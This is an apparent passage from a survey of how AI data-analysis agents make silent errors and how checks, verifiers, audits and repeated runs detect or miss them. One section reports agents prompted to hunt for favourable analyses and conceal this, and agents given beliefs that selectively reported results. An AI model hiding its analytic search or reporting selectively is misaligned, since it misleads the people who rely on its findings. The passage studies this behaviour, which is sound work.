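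Suppose a query keeps the rows where the country is "United States", but the column contains only "USA" and "Canada". Without a check, the query would run and return no rows. RADAR rejects it and shows the agent the actual values, but only if Probe has already listed every value in the column. If the agent has seen only a preview, RADAR lets the query run, because "United States" may occur further down the column.

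To decide whether the list is complete, RADAR compares its length with the number of different non-missing values in the column, d. It treats the list as complete only if

0 < d ≤ a fixed limit, and the list contains exactly d values with no repeats.

This makes a false alarm unlikely, but the rule accepts any value that exists, so it would have allowed the filter for "true" that excluded the blank rules in the DABstep question about NexPay fees.

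RADAR has similar rules for other mistakes. It rejects column names that don't appear in any input. If a query would match every row of one table with every row of another, RADAR prompts the agent to supply a key or confirm that this is intended. In the ranking task, the agent responded by matching the entries on rank. When a filter or merge returns no rows, RADAR reports the values and keys involved but leaves the decision to the agent, since an empty result can be correct.

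#### Results and remaining errors

Both systems used the same model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash. With RADAR, silent errors fell from 405 to 289, and runs that delivered no result fell from 84 to 24. Yan and colleagues also removed parts of RADAR to measure what each contributed. One part is an initial exploration that retrieves relevant rows and passages and records how much of each file the agent has seen. The last three columns of the table are scores in per cent.

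| System | Silent errors | KramaBench | DA-Code | DABstep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DS-STAR | 405 | 48.4 | 46.4 | 32.9 |
| RADAR | 289 | 72.3 | 52.9 | 52.4 |
| RADAR without exploration | 409 | 61.6 | 48.9 | 44.2 |
| RADAR without checks | 377 | 64.6 | 50.6 | 42.2 |

Without the checks, RADAR made 88 more silent errors. This version also lacked RADAR's feedback and automatic repairs, so the difference doesn't measure the effect of the rejections alone. Without the exploration, RADAR made about as many silent errors as DS-STAR even though the checks were still active, so checks between steps evidently can't make up for a poor understanding of the files.

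Errors in transforming the data fell most, from 12.4 to 3.7 per cent of delivered results. Errors in selecting the data fell only from 17.6 to 15.6 per cent and remained the most common type. One would expect this difference from rules that compare an operation with the data, because they can detect a merge without a key but cannot distinguish a filter for the wrong group of records from a filter for the right one.

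The checks added little cost. RADAR cost $1.16 for all 104 KramaBench tasks and took 89 seconds per task, while DS-STAR cost $3.47 and took 307 seconds per task. RADAR did slightly worse on the easy DABstep questions, with 80.6 per cent correct against 86.1 per cent, a difference of only four questions. Yan and colleagues do not report how often RADAR rejected a correct operation.

RADAR was also not tested with the leading models. With GPT-5.6 Luna, it scored 73.8 per cent on KramaBench, below the 82.4 per cent that Opus 5.5 reached with ordinary tools. A model that already inspects the data carefully may benefit less from these checks.

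### Review by another model

A language model can compare an analysis with the question, which fixed rules can't do. *DS-STAR* (Nam, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that does this. The system first writes a description of every file. A planner then proposes one step, a coder implements it, and a verifier reads the question, the plan, the code and its output to decide whether the plan is sufficient to answer the question. If it isn't, a router either asks for another step or identifies a wrong one. If a step is wrong, the system deletes it and everything after it, then plans again from there.

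The researchers tested several reduced versions on DABstep with Gemini 2.5 Pro. Scores are percentages correct.

| Version | Easy questions | Hard questions |
|---|---|---|
| Complete system | 87.5 | 45.2 |
| Verifier sees only the question and the plan | 83.3 | 43.9 |
| Much smaller model as verifier | 83.3 | 42.6 |
| No router | 79.2 | 40.0 |
| No verifier | 83.3 | 34.7 |
| No file descriptions | 75.0 | 27.0 |

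Removing the verifier lowered the score on hard questions by more than ten points. However, that version also lost step-by-step planning, because it wrote its whole plan at once and stopped as soon as the code ran. When the verifier stayed but had no access to the code or its output, the score fell by only 1.3 points, or five questions. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from planning in small steps, and little from inspecting the results. The file descriptions mattered most, as the exploration did in RADAR.

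On ten practice tasks, DS-STAR cost $0.23 and took 176 seconds per task, compared with $0.09 and 73 seconds for a simple agent.

Such a review can miss many errors. The audit by Yan and colleagues found 405 wrong results from DS-STAR, although the verifier may not have approved all of them, because DS-STAR also returns an answer when it runs out of rounds. The verifier in Sourati and colleagues' study had the same weakness and approved most of the wrong answers that remained.

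A review can also make correct work worse. On 100 simple database questions, ADP-MA scored 61 per cent when a model criticised its plans and 68 per cent when it didn't. The criticism often concerned unlikely cases, such as a filter that returns no rows, and the changes it prompted introduced new errors. The reviews also raised the average time from 133 to 357 seconds. The paper suggests using this kind of review only for complex tasks.

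#### Scoring each step

A process reward model scores each step of an agent's work. An agent can attempt a task several times and return the attempt with the best scores. Qiu, Du and colleagues (2026) found in *Rewarding the Scientific Process* that existing process reward models, made for mathematics and general reasoning, worked poorly for data analysis.

The existing reward models missed silent errors because they only read the code and its output. In one case, an agent was supposed to mark a 5.5-kilometre zone around proposed roads on a map of deforestation. The code ran and saved an image without the zone, but the reward model rated the step correct. These models also gave low scores to harmless exploration. An agent might guess a column name, see an error message and correct the name, and the reward model would treat the guess as a fatal mistake.

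Qiu and colleagues trained a small model, DataPRM, that can run its own code to check a step. It gives a correct step 1 point, a mistake that the agent can still correct 0.5, and a mistake that ruins the analysis 0. They then had a larger model, Qwen3-235B, attempt each DABstep question 16 times and compared ways of choosing an answer:

| How the system chose the answer | Correct |
|---|---|
| Most common answer | 38.0% |
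| DeepSeek-V3.2 as judge | 36.9% |
| Reward model for mathematics, 72 billion parameters | 29.1% |
| DataPRM, 4 billion parameters | 40.9% |

DataPRM did best, but it beat a simple vote by only 2.9 points, or 13 of 450 questions. The reward model for mathematics did worse with 16 attempts than with 8, apparently because the extra attempts gave it more convincing wrong answers to choose from.

Qiu and colleagues conclude that a verifier for data analysis needs to interact with the data, but their comparison supports this only modestly. A version that could only reason about the steps scored 38.9 per cent, while versions that could also run code on the data scored 39.8 per cent, a difference of four questions. Scoring recoverable mistakes separately added about one more point.

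A check with DataPRM used about 21,500 tokens and took 25 seconds on average, or 3.3 seconds when many checks ran in parallel. Generating the 16 attempts takes additional tokens and time. No method of choosing among them can help if all 16 contain the same mistake.

### Comparing the stated method with the query

Trace auditing compares the method an agent states with the query or code that ran. In the eye-disease study, it could have revealed that the code included the injection count, contrary to Claude's plan.

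*Trace Integrity for LLM Data Agents* (Dutta and Moharir, 2026) proposes that the agent write an execution contract before its query. This contract describes the calculation, whereas ADP-MA's contracts describe the input and output tables. For a question about revenue per active customer by region, it would list the tables and the key that joins them, the rule that excludes trial accounts, the grouping by region, and the division of total revenue by the number of customers. A program can then check whether the SQL contains each part, and it reports a mismatch if, for example, the query has no filter for trial accounts.

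The researchers tested this with Claude Haiku 4.5 on 100 database questions. In one condition the model wrote only SQL, in another it wrote a short summary first, and in the third it wrote a contract first. The program also compared each query with a reference query, which wouldn't be available in ordinary use.

Dutta and Moharir emphasise that about half of the correct answers came from queries that failed the audit. Such an answer may be right by luck and go wrong when the data change. But some of these queries were probably fine, because the audit can reject a valid query that is written differently from the reference. The sample is also small, so with a contract the true share could be anywhere from 26 to 67 per cent.

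The counts also show how well the audit separates right answers from wrong ones:

| What the model wrote | Correct answers when the audit passed | Correct answers when the audit failed |
|---|---|---|
| SQL only | 9 of 39 (23%) | 11 of 61 (18%) |
| Summary, then SQL | 9 of 43 (21%) | 13 of 57 (23%) |
| Contract, then SQL | 13 of 40 (33%) | 11 of 60 (18%) |

Without a contract, whether a query passed the audit had almost no relation to whether its answer was correct. Queries with a contract were more often correct if they passed, but two-thirds of those that passed still gave a wrong answer. The audit is therefore too unreliable to accept or reject results automatically. It is more useful for pointing a person to possible errors, such as a missing filter.

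*LEDGER* (2026) presents a tool for that kind of inspection. The tool records how files, code and results depend on one another, so a reviewer can trace a finding in the report back through the plot and tables to the source data. In a test with hourly air-quality measurements, the record also showed where the agent had made an error and how it had changed the code to repair it. The reviewer still has to judge whether the repair was right.

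## Do repeated runs of the same analysis agree?

Repeated runs often disagree, even when the data and the question stay the same. In *When AI Analysts Disagree*, Gao and Xiao (2026) had 150 agents estimate how trading in one investment fund changed over ten years. Some found that volume grew by about 6 per cent a year and others that it fell by about 5 per cent, because they measured volume in different units. Running an analysis many times can expose such choices but can't show that a result is right, because the runs may share a mistake.

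### Three sources of disagreement

A single run may contain a coding error. An agent in the finance study merged its tables incorrectly and got a column of zeros, so its estimate was unusable.

Two correct runs can also differ because the instructions left a choice open. In step 2 of the New Brunswick pipeline, only the first record of a person in a post counts as a new appointment. Cui and Alexander found that scripts broke ties between records differently, so different records came first.

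The third source is randomness in the model, which can write different code each time it receives the same prompt. For *ArrivalBench*, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote five data pipelines for each task from an unchanged prompt. Pipelines for the same task sometimes differed in whether they removed duplicates that arrived together.

The errors and choices in a particular run therefore often depend on chance. Setting the temperature to zero doesn't remove this randomness, since Cui and Alexander's runs still differed at that setting. Rerunning a saved script removes most of it, because a script normally gives the same output on the same data. But rerunning the script also repeats any error it contains, and someone still has to settle the open questions.

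### Nearly 5,000 runs on three datasets

In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) gave agents a dataset, a hypothesis and the exact quantity to estimate. The study used four models and five personas, which are prompt text describing the attitude the analyst should take. An AI auditor read the full record of each of the 4,946 runs and passed 3,303.

Estimates still varied widely among the runs that passed. For the question about television news, they ranged from negative to positive. Bertran and colleagues trace the spread to choices like these:

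| Question | Choices that varied between runs |
|---|---|
| Do football referees give more red cards to players with darker skin? | Type of regression, grouping of the standard errors, treatment of rare events |
| Does AI assistance make programmers slower? | Allowance for differences between programmers, handling of zeros, control variables |
| Do people who watch more television news hold policy views closer to their ideology? | Number of control variables, type of regression, calculation of standard errors, pooling of survey years |

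The share of runs that supported the hypothesis also depended on the agent's persona. It was 34 to 66 percentage points higher with the most confirmation-seeking persona than with the sceptical one, but the prompt for the confirmation-seeking persona told the agent to search for the most favourable analysis and not to mention this in its report. Merely describing the hypothesis as plausible or implausible made a modest difference. The auditor rejected more than half of the runs that searched for support, compared with just over a fifth of the others. Excluding the rejected runs narrowed the gap but did not close it.

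The full spread therefore includes runs with different models and instructions, so someone who repeats one neutral prompt with one model would probably see less variation. More precise instructions may also reduce the spread. When Bertran and colleagues gave agents one human team's written method from an earlier study of the red-card data, the agents' estimates clustered around that team's result.

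### The finance study and AI peer review

Gao and Xiao's November 2026 study repeats an experiment in which 164 human research teams tested six hypotheses about financial markets on shared data. The study used 150 agents, 100 running Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 50 running Claude Opus 4.6, to analyse every trade and price quote for a large American stock fund from 2015 to 2024. For each hypothesis, an agent chose a measure and estimated its average change per year.

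The spread in the table is the width of the range containing the middle half of the estimates, in percentage points per year. The fourth column gives the spread within groups of agents that made the same choice on the point in the last column.

| Measure | Median change per year | Spread, all agents | Spread within groups | Main choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Market efficiency | −0.06% | 2.43 | 1.45–2.73 | Signed or absolute values |
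| Quoted spread (gap between buying and selling prices) | −6.21% | 0.43 | 0.003–0.11 | Logarithms or plain values |
| Realised spread (what remains of that gap after prices move) | +4.75% | 5.28 | 1.26–3.26 | Weighting of trades |
| Trading volume | +5.84% | 10.69 | 0.11–0.25 | Dollars or shares |
| Volatility | +3.08% | 0.54 | 0.005–0.12 | Logarithms or plain values |
| Price impact (how far a trade moves the price) | −10.31% | 10.34 | 1.35–6.98 | Type of measure |

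For volume, the choice between counting dollars and counting shares explains almost all the disagreement. The median estimate was +6.1 per cent a year among agents that counted dollars and −4.6 per cent among those that counted shares. Both can be right because the fund's price rose, so fewer shares could be worth more money. Every agent's estimate for volume was statistically significant, so checking significance would not have shown that the answer depended on the unit. For market efficiency, no single choice explains the disagreement.

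After the first round, two AI reviewers criticised each report and the agents revised their work. Many revisions were substantial, and 42 per cent of agents changed a measure. Yet the spread of estimates changed by less than 11 per cent for every hypothesis, and estimates moved away from the median slightly more often than towards it. Review didn't produce agreement, but it may still have removed errors. If dollars and shares are both valid units, a good reviewer has no reason to push every agent towards one of them.

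The agents then read the five reports with the highest ratings. Among agents that ended up with the same measure, the spread fell by 80 to 99 per cent, largely because they copied what they had read. The changes had little analytical logic. When measuring volume, 87 per cent of the agents that had counted dollars switched to shares, while 68 per cent of those that had counted shares switched to dollars. Agreement between agents is therefore informative only if they haven't seen each other's work. In trial runs without strict separation, agents found and copied one another's files.

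Even the 150 independent agents all fitted a trend line by ordinary regression. None calculated relative changes, although 58 per cent of the human teams had. Gao and Xiao point out that the wording of the instructions may be partly responsible.

### Opposing beliefs and opposing results

In the study by Bertran and colleagues, large shifts occurred only when agents were told to search for support. Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) found in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* that a stated belief can be enough to cause such shifts. They studied four disputed questions, including whether immigration reduces support for the welfare state and whether coffee affects health. For each question, 20 agents received one belief and 20 received the opposing one. All were told to analyse the data rigorously, and none were told to reach a particular result.

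The two groups reported systematically different results on all four questions. On the immigration question, agents with a pro-immigration persona tended to report that immigration had a positive effect on support for welfare, while those with an anti-immigration persona tended to report a negative one. The gap was 72 per cent of that between human researchers with opposing views. A smaller gap remained after Miao and colleagues shuffled the immigration figures between countries and years, which removed any real relationship with support for welfare.

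Each agent tried ten analyses in each of ten rounds and then chose one of the 100 to report. In the first round, the two groups had nearly the same results. The gap between them grew as the agents saw results and decided what to try next, and again when they chose what to report. For example, two agents with opposing beliefs got almost the same negative estimate for immigration. One took it as evidence, while the other suspected that differences between countries had distorted the estimate, so it adjusted for them. The long search may explain why a belief alone had more influence here than in the study by Bertran and colleagues.

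An AI reviewer found no major methodological error in 137 of the 160 reports (86 per cent). Human experts reviewed 40 of the reports, and at least two of the three reviewers passed 31 (78 per cent). Miao and colleagues conclude that the main danger is selective reporting of sound analyses.

The reviews are weaker evidence of soundness than these figures suggest. The reviewers saw a summary of the variables, sample and statistical method, so they could easily have missed a faulty merge in the code. Before the AI review, another agent had also checked each script and repaired its statistical inference where necessary. The AI reviewer agreed with the human majority on 70 per cent of the reports, about the rate expected by chance if one passed 86 per cent and the other 78 per cent. The reviews do show that reading a summary is a poor way to detect a selective search.

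### Sampling the analyses someone could have run

Miao and colleagues propose comparing a reported result with many other analyses of the same data. They call the method Agentic Bootstrap, after the bootstrap in statistics, which resamples data to measure uncertainty. For the immigration question, it worked as follows:

1. A language model wrote personas with opposing beliefs and a neutral one.
2. Twenty agents per persona each tried 100 analyses and recorded all of them, about 6,000 in total.
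3. An AI reviewer removed analyses with major errors, which left 4,392.
4. The researchers located each published result within this collection.

The last step produces an "m-value":

m = 2 × the smaller of (share of analyses at or below the reported result, share at or above it)

A p-value measures how unusual a result would be across other samples of data, given the same analysis and no real effect. An m-value measures how unusual the result is among other analyses of the same data. One human team, for instance, reported an extremely significant negative effect with an m-value of 0.03. About 1.5 per cent of the agents' analyses found an effect at least as negative.

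Of 897 analyses by human teams, 13.5 per cent had an m-value below 0.05, when 5 per cent would be expected if people had drawn their analyses from the same collection. Miao and colleagues consider this consistent with substantial selective reporting. Another explanation is that people use methods the agents don't. About a fifth of the human analyses used a type of statistical model that the agents never tried, and the agents in the finance study also missed a method popular with people. An unusual m-value is a reason to examine an analysis, but it doesn't show why someone chose it.

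A different approach is to list the choices and run every combination. *An AI-Powered Multiverse Analysis of Empirical Finance Research* (Gao and Xiao, 2026) uses one agent to list the options, another to reject invalid ones, and a script to run the rest. This avoids running many agents that rediscover the same popular method. The system ran 62,409 analyses across 324 papers. Among papers that claimed an effect in a particular direction, on average only 25 per cent of the analyses found an effect in that direction that was significant at the 10 per cent level. In 16 per cent of these papers, a single choice decided whether the claim held.

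Some of that apparent fragility may come from the reanalysis. The agents reproduced only 42 per cent of the original main estimates, often with newer or different data. Where they reproduced the estimate, 41 per cent of the analyses supported the claim. Listing combinations of options also gives each combination equal weight, even if few analysts would choose it, and omits any option the agents don't propose.

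### What many runs can and can't show

Cui and Alexander advise running an analysis many times, with models from at least two providers, and looking at all the results. This is a good way to find choices that matter. When the results form clusters, as the regression slopes for New Brunswick did, someone can compare the intermediate tables from two clusters and find the first step where they differ.

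An average or a vote hides those choices. The median growth in trading volume was 5.84 per cent mainly because more agents counted dollars than shares. When Gao and Xiao repeated the first round with OpenAI's Codex, 34 of the 35 agents counted shares, and the spread was 1.7 points instead of 10.7. Someone who used only Codex would have seen the agents nearly agree, with little sign that counting dollars gives the opposite answer.

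A majority vote across runs can also be wrong. If a model makes a particular mistake in 30 per cent of runs and is otherwise right, the majority is wrong in 22 per cent of sets of three runs and 8 per cent of sets of eleven. If it makes the mistake in 70 per cent of runs, those figures rise to 78 and 92 per cent. More runs make the most common answer clearer, whether or not it is right. In the eye-disease study, for example, seven runs lost the same 184 eyes. In New Brunswick, the models' reappointment rates were almost always too low when they differed from the human analyst's, so averaging the runs would not have removed the difference.

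Repeated runs also make the same errors in other multi-step work. In *From Apparent Search Gains to Selection Failures* (2026), a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, planned sequences of tool calls. A wrong plan won the vote on 25 tasks, and the same wrong plan won again on 24 of them in an independent set of runs. In *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026), five open models answered exam questions repeatedly. When repeated answers were wrong, a stable preference for particular wrong answers explained nearly all the agreement between them.

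*LLMs as a Jury* (2026) reports that a panel of models whose errors differ can be more accurate than repeated answers from one equally accurate model. But *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models tend to share errors, especially if they are accurate or come from the same developer, so two leading models may be less independent than they seem.

Voting works best when a task has one correct output. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) tested 48 versions of a program on a million inputs. A single version failed on 387 inputs on average, while a majority vote of three failed on 131. An underspecified data analysis has no single correct output, so voting between an answer in dollars and an answer in shares doesn't have this benefit.

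A second run also helps after a crash. In *Can Coding Agents Reproduce Official Statistics?* (2026), starting again after a failure produced the exact figure in 10 of 15 cases, about as often as repairing the failed program (14 of 20). But about a fifth of the programs that ran in each condition returned a wrong figure, and these were not retried because there was no error message.

### The same pipeline on new data

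A pipeline can also give the right result today and a wrong one tomorrow. *ArrivalBench*, from October 2026, tests pipelines that update a table each time new data arrive. Eleven models each wrote five pipelines for 40 tasks. They could correct their code up to twice after a test on a snapshot, a fixed set of data. The evaluator then ran the finished pipelines again, delivering the same records in different ways, and required that

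final table = table calculated from all the records at once

The deliveries included six kinds of difficulty:

- records arrive late;
- updates arrive in the wrong order;
- the same records arrive twice;
- the pipeline crashes partway through and starts again;
- a delivery of old data repeats some records and adds missing ones;
- the data gain a new column.

The new column caused only crashes, but the other five could also produce a wrong table without an error message. The table shows six of the models. Silent failures are the share of pipelines that passed the snapshot test but later gave a wrong table. The last column shows how many of the tasks with silent failures had them again when the model wrote new pipelines from scratch.

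| Model | Passed snapshot test | Silent failures | Failing tasks that failed again |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100.0% | 7.0% | 5 of 5 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 100.0% | 16.7% | 12 of 14 |
| Kimi K3 | 99.5% | 35.2% | 13 of 19 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 100.0% | 48.2% | 19 of 20 |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next | 99.2% | 73.7% | 29 of 30 |
| Codestral | 86.0% | 79.2% | 30 of 33 |

The first five models get nearly the same results on the snapshot test, although their later failure rates differ tenfold. The failures also recur on mostly the same tasks, so writing the pipeline again would rarely expose them.

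Repeated records were harder to handle correctly than late or out-of-order ones. Sonnet 5's pipelines handled the hardest ordering problem correctly 98.9 per cent of the time, but the hardest repetition problem only 51.8 per cent.

Adding a paragraph to the prompt that warned about such deliveries eliminated the observed silent failures for GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 5. For Sonnet 5, it lowered the silent failure rate from 48.2 to 10.5 per cent, but crashes rose from 9 to 37 per cent because the new safeguards often stopped the pipeline when a duplicate arrived. Sonnet 5's total failure rate therefore fell only from 51 to 44 per cent, though most of the remaining failures were visible crashes.

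The deliveries were deliberately difficult, so these rates don't estimate how often pipelines fail in ordinary use. One person wrote all the tasks, which use a single database system. The benchmark also counts dropping very late records as a failure, although some real systems do this by design. People make similar mistakes. Four data engineers tried five of the tasks, and 57 per cent of their usable pipelines that passed the snapshot test failed silently, compared with 0 to 68 per cent for the models on those tasks.

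Running a pipeline twice on the same data is an easy way to look for faults, but it doesn't catch them all. One generated pipeline checked new sales against those already stored, so it correctly ignored a sale that arrived again in a later delivery. But when both copies arrived in the same delivery, neither was stored yet, so the pipeline added both and reported revenue of 675 instead of 425.
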